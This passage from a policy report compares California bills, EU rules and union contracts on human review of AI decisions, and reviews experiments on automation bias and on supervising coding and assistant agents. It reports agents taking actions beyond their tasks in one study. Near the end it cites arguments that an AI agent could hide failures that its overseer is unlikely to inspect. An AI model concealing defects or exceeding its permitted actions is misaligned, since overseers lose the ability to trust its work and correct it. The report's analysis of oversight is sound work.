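Another new law on algorithmic management, AB 1883, bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer workers' emotional states or to collect neural data, meaning measurements of nervous system activity. GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. An earlier, broader version of the bill would also have restricted facial recognition and stopped employers from inferring a worker's religion or disability.

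The ban may affect tools that employers already use. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) describes Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente, a large health care provider. Because her voice is hoarse, she has struggled with software that scores her empathy. The software is now illegal if an empathy score counts as an inference about her emotional state, but Kaiser may be able to keep it if the score merely rates how she sounds to callers.

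A practical advantage of a ban over review is that it works even if nobody notices an error. It is also easier for an inspector to find out whether a company uses emotion-scoring software than whether a reviewer really thought about a case. But legislators have to identify the harmful use in advance.

### Tasks reserved for people

California's new law on clinical decisions, AB 1979, became weaker as it passed through the legislature. The April version, described in the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), prohibited clinical decisions based solely on AI output and required a licensed professional to exercise independent judgment when approving a decision based on that output. The enacted version, in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), requires clinics and hospitals to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that the professional "retains the ability" to exercise independent judgment.

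The enacted version requires only that the human be able to exercise judgment, not that they do so, which affects who is at fault for rubber-stamping. Suppose a doctor approves 40 AI-drafted treatment plans an hour without reading them. Her clinic would have broken the law under the April version, but under the enacted one it can argue that nothing stopped her from reading them. A licensing board might still fault the clinic, but it would have to show that 40 plans an hour left her no real ability to judge them.

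The rest of AB 1979 is firmer. Health facilities may not use AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals, or to direct unlicensed staff in such work. The second ban prevents them from replacing a nurse with a cheaper assistant who follows an AI's instructions. These provisions cover any tool that includes AI, whatever form its output takes, so they fit AI agents much better than SB 947, which focuses on scores and recommendations. An agent that diagnosed patients and ordered their treatment by itself would clearly violate them.

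AB 2148, which Newsom signed on June 30, 2026, requires public school employees and contractors to be natural persons. CalMatters' *AB 2148* (2026) lists teachers, principals, counselors, nurses and psychologists among the staff the law covers. A school therefore cannot appoint an AI as a teacher, but the law does not limit how much of a lesson a human teacher may hand over to software.

The original bill was much broader. The March version would have stopped schools and colleges from requiring educators to use educational technology and from using AI-generated information to discipline or dismiss them, according to the Assembly Committee on Education's analysis, *AB 2148* (2026). Legislators cut these provisions because of concerns about implementation, according to Local News Matters' *New California law ensures K-12 students are being taught by humans* (2026). The cuts removed most of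 what would have affected the day-to-day use of AI. SB 928 gives similar protection to California State University faculty.

The customer service law, AB 1609, requires businesses to provide a human representative within 15 minutes of a customer's request, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions' summary. The Communications Workers of America, whose members include call center staff, sponsored the law.

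How much this law slows automation depends on how many customers ask for a human. If a company received 6,000 calls a day and each took a person 10 minutes, answering them all would take 1,000 hours of work. If one caller in ten asked for a human, the company would need 100 hours, plus some spare capacity to meet the time limit, and software could handle the rest. A bad chatbot would lead more customers to ask, so the company would have to employ more people. The law would therefore protect fewer jobs as chatbots improved.

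California also adopted a reserved-task rule for lawyers. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a law that prohibits lawyers from "fully" handing over core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI. Like "solely" in SB 947 and "independently" in AB 1979, "fully" rules out the extreme case. In practice, it is hard to decide how much a person must contribute before a process stops being fully automated, and none of the three words specifies an amount.

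### The right to override that California did not enact

Union leaders had told Newsom that his decisions on a slate of nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president. Johnson reports that they won seven and that the two vetoed bills concerned health care workers. These were most likely AB 2575 and SB 903. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that Newsom vetoed both on September 30, the day he signed SB 947 and AB 1979.

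SB 903 would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but required a licensed professional to interpret the result. AB 2575 matters more for human control because it dealt with what happens when a clinician disagrees with the software. *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, from the bill's sponsor, National Nurses United, describes a right for health care workers to override unsafe AI output without fear of retaliation.

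According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill's April 2026 version, a worker who suffered retaliation could have complained to the labor commissioner. If a patient sued over harm from a clinical AI system, the companies that developed, selected or deployed it could not have escaped liability by arguing that a nurse or doctor should have overridden it. This would have removed much of the moral crumple zone in health care.

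Supporters of AB 2575 argued that clinicians risk blame if they follow a software's bad recommendation and retaliation if they reject it. One critic in Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575 rage against the machine* read the bill as shielding any clinician who overrode the software and harmed a patient as a result. Assemblymember Liz Ortega, who wrote the bill, replied that nurses would still have to follow the standard of care.

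The critic raises a real problem, since Green found that people often override good recommendations as well as bad ones. But the April version prohibited retaliation based solely on an override. A hospital could still have disciplined a nurse for negligent treatment, even if she had rejected an AI's advice. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to an unconditional right to override than to this bill.

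After the vetoes, California law preserves clinicians' ability to disagree with an AI but has no matching protection for those who do. Other whistleblower and employment laws may help some of them, but they would have to bring their cases under rules written for other purposes.

### SB 1011 and the power grid

SB 1011, a 2026 bill on AI in gas and electric utilities, came much closer to specifying what effective human control requires. Its sponsors included the California Federation of Labor Unions and three locals of the Utility Workers Union of America. The bill would have required the California Public Utilities Commission to adopt standards for utilities' use of AI by January 1, 2028.

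The April version, which the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1011* (2026) analyzes, set four conditions for the staff who review and approve AI:

- relevant expertise in the area of operations that the AI affects;
- enough information, time and access to data to evaluate its output;
- "unimpeded authority to reject, modify, or defer implementation" without adverse consequences for the reviewer;
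- no workflow, performance metric or pressure that makes rejection "functionally impractical".

These conditions address most of Wagner's warning signs of a powerless human. The April version also covered staffing, which the other California laws do not cover. Utilities would have had to show that they employed enough people in the reviewers' job classifications for review to be more than a formality.

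The bill also applied unusually broadly within its industry. It required human review and approval of AI that carried out operational decisions without a built-in approval step, and of AI whose recommendations took effect automatically. The requirement also covered any act by an AI that could foreseeably injure someone or cause an outage. It would have covered an AI agent that reconfigured part of the grid, even if the agent never scored anyone.

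The Senate Appropriations Committee approved the bill with amendments on May 14. GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026) reproduces the amended text of May 18, which deletes all four conditions, including the reviewers' "unimpeded authority" and their protection from performance metrics. Instead of listing AI actions in detail, the amended bill would have the commission identify uses that are high-risk, safety-sensitive or of material operational impact and set requirements for reviewing them. It keeps a vaguer staffing rule, under which the commission would decide how many people "meaningful" review requires.

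This amendment left the commission free to restore the four conditions in its own standards, and it might have drafted them with more technical care than a legislature would. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1011* (2026) suggests that the commission might have to judge the right level of review case by case. But the utilities would have had another chance to argue against each condition, and a reviewer whose manager was angry would have had no statute to cite.

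The May version kept a stronger power for the commission, which could prohibit a utility from using a model that would harm safe, affordable and reliable service. This is institutional oversight, closer to what Green recommends than to a human in the loop, and it could stop a dangerous system before any reviewer had to catch its mistakes.

Opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce, several public utilities and two large private ones, San Diego Gas and Electric and Southern California Gas. Some argued that the commission was not equipped to regulate AI. The Chamber objected that the definition of an AI model was broad enough to cover decades of ordinary control technology, including systems that manage outages and power plants. The Chamber's objection has some force, because parts of an electrical grid must react to a fault in a fraction of a second, and waiting for a person to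 approve the response could cause the damage the rule was meant to prevent. The bill would have needed a way to separate such automatic protection from decisions that can wait.

McNerney, who wrote both SB 1011 and SB 947, moved SB 1011 to the Senate's inactive file on May 28. It was still there in mid-July, and the full Senate had not voted on it. Its lead union sponsor did not include it among the new laws the union celebrated in September.

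A related bill, SB 833, was even stricter. It would have required state agencies that run or oversee critical infrastructure to have a person monitor their AI systems in real time and approve every plan or action before the system carried it out. The bill was pending in the Assembly in May 2026. Requiring approval for every action would greatly restrict agents, but it risks the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe. The April version of SB 1011 addressed this problem better because it also protected the reviewers' time and staffing.

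### European rules

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. It allows them when they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organization that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

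The GDPR covers far more decisions than SB 947, including decisions on loans and insurance. But where those two exceptions apply, the person affected generally has to ask for human intervention after the automated decision, whereas SB 947 requires corroboration whether or not the worker asks. If software makes 1,000 unfavorable decisions and 50 people request intervention, a human examines only 5 percent of the decisions. That share might be higher for wrong decisions, since people with good grounds for complaint have more reason to ask, but many of them won't know the software made a mistake.

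The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 is narrower and much more demanding. It covers companies that organize work through apps, such as ride-hailing and food delivery platforms, and gave member states until December 2, 2026 to put its rules into national law. Its provisions on automated management protect self-employed people as well as employees, coverage that California's unions lost with SB 7.

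Article 10 of the directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. It also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their automated systems. These people must have the competence, training and authority to do this, including the authority to override automated decisions, and the directive protects them from dismissal or discipline for using that authority. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how their systems' decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives taking part.

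Article 11 adds a right to an explanation and a review. Workers can ask a platform to reconsider a decision, and the platform must send a precise and reasoned reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

The directive includes the main protections that California's legislators removed from SB 1011 and that Newsom vetoed in AB 2575. Its wording still allows rubber-stamping, because a manager can formally "take" a decision by clicking to accept a recommendation. A reviewer with training, adequate staffing and job security has less reason to rubber-stamp than the unspecified human in SB 947.

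### What union contracts add

Contracts can be more exact than statutes because they apply to one employer or industry. Under the Teamsters' national agreement with the delivery company UPS, for example, UPS may not fire a driver based solely on GPS data unless the driver was dishonest. For other offenses, it must confirm the violation through direct observation or other corroborating evidence.

Unlike SB 947, this clause requires evidence from outside the machine. If the tracker showed a van standing still for 40 minutes, UPS could not confirm a violation by checking the tracker again. Someone would have to observe the driver or find another record. The exception for dishonesty is a significant gap, since an employer may be tempted to describe an unexplained stop as an attempt to cheat.

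Hospital contracts negotiated by the California Nurses Association include clauses that prohibit new technology from limiting nurses' clinical judgment. The wording resembles that of AB 1979, but the law relies mainly on licensing boards for enforcement, while a union can file a grievance under its contract and usually take the dispute to an arbitrator.

Dockworkers have gone further and won a ban on fully automated terminals and equipment. The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents workers at ports on the East and Gulf Coasts, has the ban in a master contract that runs to 2030. The union and the port employers have defined "fully automated" as machinery "devoid of human interaction". The ban strongly restricts machines that work entirely alone, but the definition doesn't set a minimum amount of interaction. One person supervising several cranes from a control room interacts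 with all of them, so the number of jobs depends on separate staffing rules. The ban also doesn't make the supervisor any better at noticing a crane's mistake.

The Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with the Hollywood studios protects the status and pay of human writers. AI cannot count as a writer, and a studio may not use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay. A studio may not require a writer to use AI, and it must tell writers when material it gives them is AI-generated. Writers may use AI if the company consents.

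These terms allow a studio to generate a draft with AI, but they remove much of the savings because the writer who reworks it earns the same credit and pay as if no AI had been involved. The writer controls the content by rewriting the draft. In the same agreement, the guild reserved the right to argue that training AI on its members' work is unlawful. That clause preserves a legal claim about how AI models are developed, but it does not give writers a role in the training.

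### Comparing the texts

The ratings below concern the wording of the rules. They do not measure how well employers comply or how many errors reviewers catch.

| Text | Reach | Brake | Override authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal of employees when software is the main basis | Low: one check per case | Partial: a failed check blocks the output, but the reviewer has no express protection |
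| AB 1979 | Clinical work that requires a license, including work by AI agents | High for AI acting alone, low for AI that drafts for a clinician | Partial: the clinician keeps the ability to judge, without express protection |
| AB 2148 | Public school posts | High for replacing staff, none for AI as a teaching tool | None stated |
| SB 1011, April version (not enacted) | Consequential AI actions in gas and electric utilities | High: prior approval and staffing rules | Strong |
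| SB 1011, May version (not enacted) | High-risk or operationally important AI in utilities | Left to the regulator | Left to the regulator |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Fully automated decisions with significant effects, in most sectors | Low where an exception applies | Limited: a right to human intervention, with few details about the reviewer |
| Platform Work Directive | Automated management of platform workers | Medium: humans must decide on account closures | Strong |
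| UPS contract, GPS clause | Dismissals based on vehicle tracking | Low: outside evidence in most cases | None stated |
| Dockworkers' master contract | Cargo handling at East and Gulf Coast ports | High for full automation | None stated |

The rules that most strongly guarantee a human's authority to override a machine apply only to narrow fields, and one of them never became law. The dockworkers' contract and AB 2148 most clearly prevent machines from replacing people, but they do not help the remaining humans correct a machine. None of these texts requires human approval before a developer trains a more capable model or gives it access to the company's own systems.

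### Federal attempts to override state rules

Federal action could also override the state laws in this comparison. The House of Representatives passed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation in May 2025 as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 that July. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could also lose some federal broadband funding under the order.

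An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The administration needs a court to strike the law down or Congress to pass a statute that overrides it. In the meantime, the threat of litigation or lost funding may discourage legislators from adopting new rules.

Two California laws from 2026, SB 947 and AB 1883, exempt certain work on aircraft, national security, defense and space, but only where an employer reasonably needs the system to comply with a federal law, regulation or binding contract. SB 7 had a wider exemption for any employer meeting federal requirements on products or services for the government.

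Union contracts would be harder to override, because a federal statute aimed at state AI laws would ordinarily leave private agreements in place. UPS would still owe its drivers corroborating evidence even if SB 947 were overridden. But this protection applies only where a union has bargained for it, while SB 947 covers employees across California whether or not they belong to a union.

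## Experiments on people who check machine decisions

Review rules are based on the assumption that reviewers can tell when a machine's decision is wrong. Psychologists tested that assumption in flight simulators long before employers used AI to discipline workers.

In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and the people without it did better. Those who had the aid missed events it failed to point out (errors of omission). They also followed its advice when other, fully accurate instruments contradicted it (errors of commission). The World Economic Forum notes that professional pilots made the same mistakes in classic simulator studies, with error rates of around 55 percent when the information needed to catch the problem was available. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich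 Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions don't prevent it.

Researchers later began to compare the machine's results alone with those of the machine and a human reviewer together, and found that the reviewer can make results worse. They also found that people often reject good advice from the machine, so trusting it too much is not the only problem.

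### Whether a human improves on the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people, the AI, and the two together performed. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as a review rule requires.

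Vaccaro and colleagues express the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Humans with AI did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger (g = −0.27) in tasks where people chose among fixed options, such as whether to approve something.

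The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both of them (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding a person lowered performance (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for three tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues compare the results for two of them:

| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Together |
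|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The human reviewers reduced wrong bird identifications from 27 to 10 per 100, but increased wrong verdicts on hotel reviews from 27 to 31 per 100. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine.

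If this pattern holds, review rules will reduce average accuracy in more and more jobs as AI improves. That is a serious drawback, but the rules may still be worthwhile, because average accuracy counts every mistake equally. A reviewer who wrongly rejects a few harmless recommendations but stops one that would kill a patient might be well worth having, and the meta-analysis did not measure this kind of benefit. Its results also varied enormously between experiments, nearly all of which tested AI that gave advice but took no action itself.

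A 2024 trial with 50 physicians, which *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes, found a similar pattern.

The physicians had trained in family, internal or emergency medicine, and each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The median score was 76 percent for those with access to a language model and 74 percent for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

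### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

European law relies on human oversight to prevent discrimination by automated systems. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether such oversight works in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

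The researchers first paid 528 other people to play applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict the applicants' performance. A "generic" model used gender and nationality, and favored men strongly and Germans somewhat. A "fair" model ignored both. Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either alone or with the advice of one model, and earned money according to how well a chosen applicant had performed.

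The researchers warned professionals using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but they followed its advice as often as others followed the fair model's. Neither group followed the advice closely. Even when a model graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals picked that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following the advice.

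Even this weak influence changed who got chosen. Professionals who worked alone favored women over men. This preference disappeared with the fair model, and the generic model led to discrimination against women and Italians.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe the behavior as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow advice from software, rather than automation bias. The professionals overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences. Letting reviewers override a machine can therefore introduce their prejudices into a decision, as well as prevent bias from the machine. In later interviews and workshops, 13 of the participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

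### Doctors given wrong answers

Doctors in several experiments trusted faulty advice far more than the recruiters and bankers did. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

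Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. Accuracy among inexperienced radiologists fell from 80 percent to 20 percent. Experience helped a great deal, but even very experienced radiologists misjudged most of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. Part of the gap reflects how much the correct suggestions helped, because neither figure comes from radiologists working without a suggestion.

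Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. NEJM Clinician summarizes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT, which about 70 percent used. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. The physicians who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, even though they had been trained and could ignore the tool.

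The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another simulated study, in which 223 health professionals were less accurate when the AI gave wrong advice than when they worked without AI.

Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring about whether specialists just copy what a machine tells them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which some specialists received material from a chatbot before seeing a patient. Their clinical notes were almost indistinguishable from those of colleagues without the chatbot, so they had apparently not just copied its assessments. But the researchers did not plant errors, so it is unclear how many bad assessments the specialists would have caught.

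### People who supervise agents

People who supervise an agent often have to judge finished work instead of a single recommendation. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic programming skills each complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed an automated check in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the check. The instructions included a warning that code could pass the check and still be wrong.

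Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were results, or 39 percent. In 79 percent of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the required check, but often they did the wrong thing. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a canceled charge would not necessarily expose this. To find the error, a participant had to enter a charge and an equal refund and see that the balance was not zero.

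Participants noticed 32 of the 71 defects (45 percent) and fixed 28 of those 32 (88 percent), the two rates that make up oversight value. They had far more trouble noticing defects than fixing them, so a mandate that only gave these reviewers more power to reject the agent's work would have improved the results very little.

The share of silent defects fixed also rose with skill, from 17 percent for beginners to 39 percent for intermediate programmers and 57 percent for advanced programmers, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Under a law that requires "a human", as SB 947 does, an employer could appoint someone at any of these skill levels.

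In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

One group of 34 people had to allow or deny each of the agent's actions. They approved 40 percent of the actions that went beyond the task and took about eight seconds over each decision. Some of these approvals were probably sensible. Thirty of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome. Without that item, the approval rate falls to 32 percent.

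A second group saw only the 10 actions that an AI model had flagged, including all seven that went too far. They approved 46 percent of those seven. Having fewer requests did not make them noticeably stricter. A third group set rules in advance for categories such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and approved two thirds of the excessive actions when the agent asked. All three groups reported a high sense of control. The experiment used no real money or accounts, and Yan added people to the third group without random assignment, so that group's results are less certain.

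Better displays may not make people's checks more accurate. In the user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate.

A person can still provide a kind of check that other agents lack. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a human who worked with a team of agents on three experiments. The human caught 12, 12 and 26 percent of the errors that one group of agents made. Agents tended to find problems in code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical sense. The study observed only one team and had no control group, but it suggests that a human reviewer is most useful as one check among several.

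### Why reviewers miss errors

Anchoring explains part of the failure. A person who sees a suggested answer first tends to start from it and adjust too little, as the radiologists probably did. The effect is probably stronger when checking is hard. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to a machine as its output becomes harder to verify.

Workload makes people look for shortcuts. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked subject experts to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Programmers also take shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found, according to Mitchell and colleagues,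 that developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

The request for approval may also omit what the reviewer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyzes reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

Rare errors are hard to catch because people become less careful after a run of good work. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Outside the laboratory, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found in *Habituation at the Gate* that reviewers of AI-written code approved more and commented less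 as they gained experience.

If rarity does lower detection, most of these experiments make reviewers look better than they are. A third of the coding tasks had a silent defect and another third had a visible one. An employer would probably stop using software that made that many mistakes. Where one output in 500 is wrong, a reviewer might go weeks without seeing an error.

### Skill loss and the overseer

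Mitchell and colleagues argue that Bainbridge's irony of automation makes the problem worse over time. People who approve an agent's work instead of doing it themselves get less practice, so they gradually lose the knowledge and judgment they need to supervise it.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorize as they happen. They also expect agents to change faster than people can adjust. They disagree that better explanations and logs will be enough, because people must still have the energy and expertise to use them.

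The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centers performed without AI, before and after the centers began using AI to find polyps. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, as HMP Global Learning Network reported. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

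This was an observational study that did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so some other change at the centers might explain the drop. The association remained after the researchers accounted for patients' age and sex. It is also unclear whether the doctors had lost skill or were making less effort, a possibility that an expert raised in comments to the Science Media Centre. Complacent doctors might recover more quickly than those who had lost skill, who would need to practice.

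Other research on colonoscopy does not show the same decline. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, calls the evidence inconsistent and cites a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss of skill. An editorial on another study is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*.

Two results from the coding experiment also count against a simple version of the argument by Mitchell and colleagues. Participants who often delegated work to agents were no worse at fixing silent defects than those who seldom did. And participants' fix rate for silent defects rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, after the researchers showed them how their first three programs had performed. Practice may explain some of that gain, and an experiment with 36 people could easily miss a gradual decline. Still, supervising a machine does not always seem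 to make people worse at it. Reviewers may improve when they learn about their mistakes, but many workplaces never tell them.

### What helps, and what a mandate could require

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest test of a remedy, a randomized trial. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained serious errors. One group saw only the recommendations, as in the familiar arrangement. The other group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy rate and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, and scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

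The trial can't separate the effect of the accuracy rate from that of the traffic light. Three other AI models produced the ratings behind the light, so the light would help much less with an error that all the models shared. A mandate could require employers to tell reviewers how often a system is wrong and to mark the doubtful cases.

Reviewers can also commit to their own judgment before they see the machine's, which prevents anchoring. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. Dissanayake and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that they can reduce overreliance on AI. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people may dislike systems that use them. Deciding first also takes up much of the time the software saves, so employers are unlikely to adopt the practice unless a rule requires it. Under such a rule, a manager would decide whether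 a warehouse packer deserved dismissal before opening her productivity score.

Independent information seems especially valuable. In the coding experiment, participants fixed the defect in 26 of the 35 cases where they had produced evidence that could expose it, and in only two of the other 36. Skilled programmers were probably more likely to think of the right test, so forcing everyone to gather more evidence would help less than these figures suggest. A clause could require the reviewer to consult at least one source that the software did not use, which is close to what the UPS contract already requires for GPS data.

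Spending more time is associated with better detection, although it is hard to say how much of the improvement the extra time causes. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed, but some of the extra time went into the repair itself. In an eight-hour day, a reviewer could handle 44 cases at the slower pace and 83 at the faster one. A limit on cases per reviewer would prevent an employer from setting quotas that reviewers could meet only at the faster pace.

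Planted errors would reveal whether reviewers are paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes "habituation testing", in which an evaluator slips incorrect proposals into the reviewer's queue and blocks them before they take effect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of duties or retraining. Both ideas are only proposals. If attention fades after a single correct task, an occasional planted error would measure attention but do little to maintain it. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, so a union would have good reason to demand that employers not discipline reviewers over the results.

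The evidence for explanations is weaker than their popularity suggests. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no reliable difference on average, and in some studies they increased trust in wrong answers. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, however, physicians were better at correcting a model's errors when its output included an explanation of its reasoning. A right to explanations for workers or reviewers may be desirable for other reasons, but it should not be the only safeguard.

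| Remedy | Evidence | Possible clause | Does SB 947 require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates and warnings | One randomized trial | Employer discloses tested error rates and marks doubtful cases | No |
| Judging first | Experiments on cognitive forcing | Reviewer records a decision before seeing the output | No |
| Independent information | Association in one experiment | Reviewer consults a source the system did not use | Optional |
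| More time | Association in one experiment | Limit on cases per reviewer | No |
| Planted errors | Proposals | Regular tests, with no discipline based on results | No |

SB 947's duty to corroborate comes closest to requiring independent information, but it lets the reviewer rely on the system's own data. A reviewer who does so is much like the participants who reran the supplied example. The law would fit the evidence better if it replaced "or" with "and", so that the reviewer had to examine both the system's data and other information.

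### Reviewers with a job to lose

Most participants in these experiments worked for an hour or so, on invented cases, for a small payment. The recruiters and bankers earned about €4 to €6 on average. Real stakes might make people more careful. One participant in the coding experiment said the tasks felt unimportant and that he or she would check more if the consequences were serious. Doctors and nurses who could lose their licenses might catch more errors than the experiments suggest.

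Employment can also have the opposite effect, because a personnel officer whose manager wants a dismissal to go through has a reason to find that the score is correct. None of these experiments compared reviewers protected from retaliation with unprotected ones, or union members with other workers, so they can't show how much the override clauses in the Platform Work Directive, or those that Governor Newsom vetoed, would improve detection. Participants in the coding experiment had no manager to fear and still missed most of the silent defects, so protection alone would probably not have helped them notice more.

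The experiments also used errors that no AI system was trying to hide. Researchers chose most of them in advance, and a careful person could find them with the information available. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to the people who judge it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI-produced research is therefore likely to contain systematic errors that human reviewers would miss. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could hide its failures. A reviewer who catches 39 percent of accidental defects in short programs would presumably catch a smaller share of defects that an AI had deliberately concealed.

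## What operator rules do to driverless vehicles, trains and cockpits

Public roads provide evidence on operator rules that laboratory studies can't. Alphabet's Waymo has run driverless taxis for years, and American cities disagree about whether each car should carry a person who can take over. *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the company had about 4,000 driverless vehicles in 15 cities by September 2026, up from 700 in early 2025.

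### A monitor in every robotaxi

On October 1, 2026, the Minneapolis City Council passed an ordinance that would have required a human safety monitor in every autonomous rideshare vehicle. The monitor would have needed a driver's license and "immediate access to controls for steering, braking, and acceleration", and would have earned at least the minimum wage.

According to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026), supporters argued mainly that thousands of rideshare drivers could lose their work without the rule. They also noted that the rule would not take effect until October 2027, giving the city time to study the cars.

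Waymo's local policy manager called the ordinance a "de facto ban", and a spokesperson for Mayor Jacob Frey called it "a back door ban". Frey explained his veto the next day in an interview (Longworth, 2026, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*). On October 15, the council's attempt to override the veto got seven votes, two short of the nine needed. According to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026), the backers promised another attempt.

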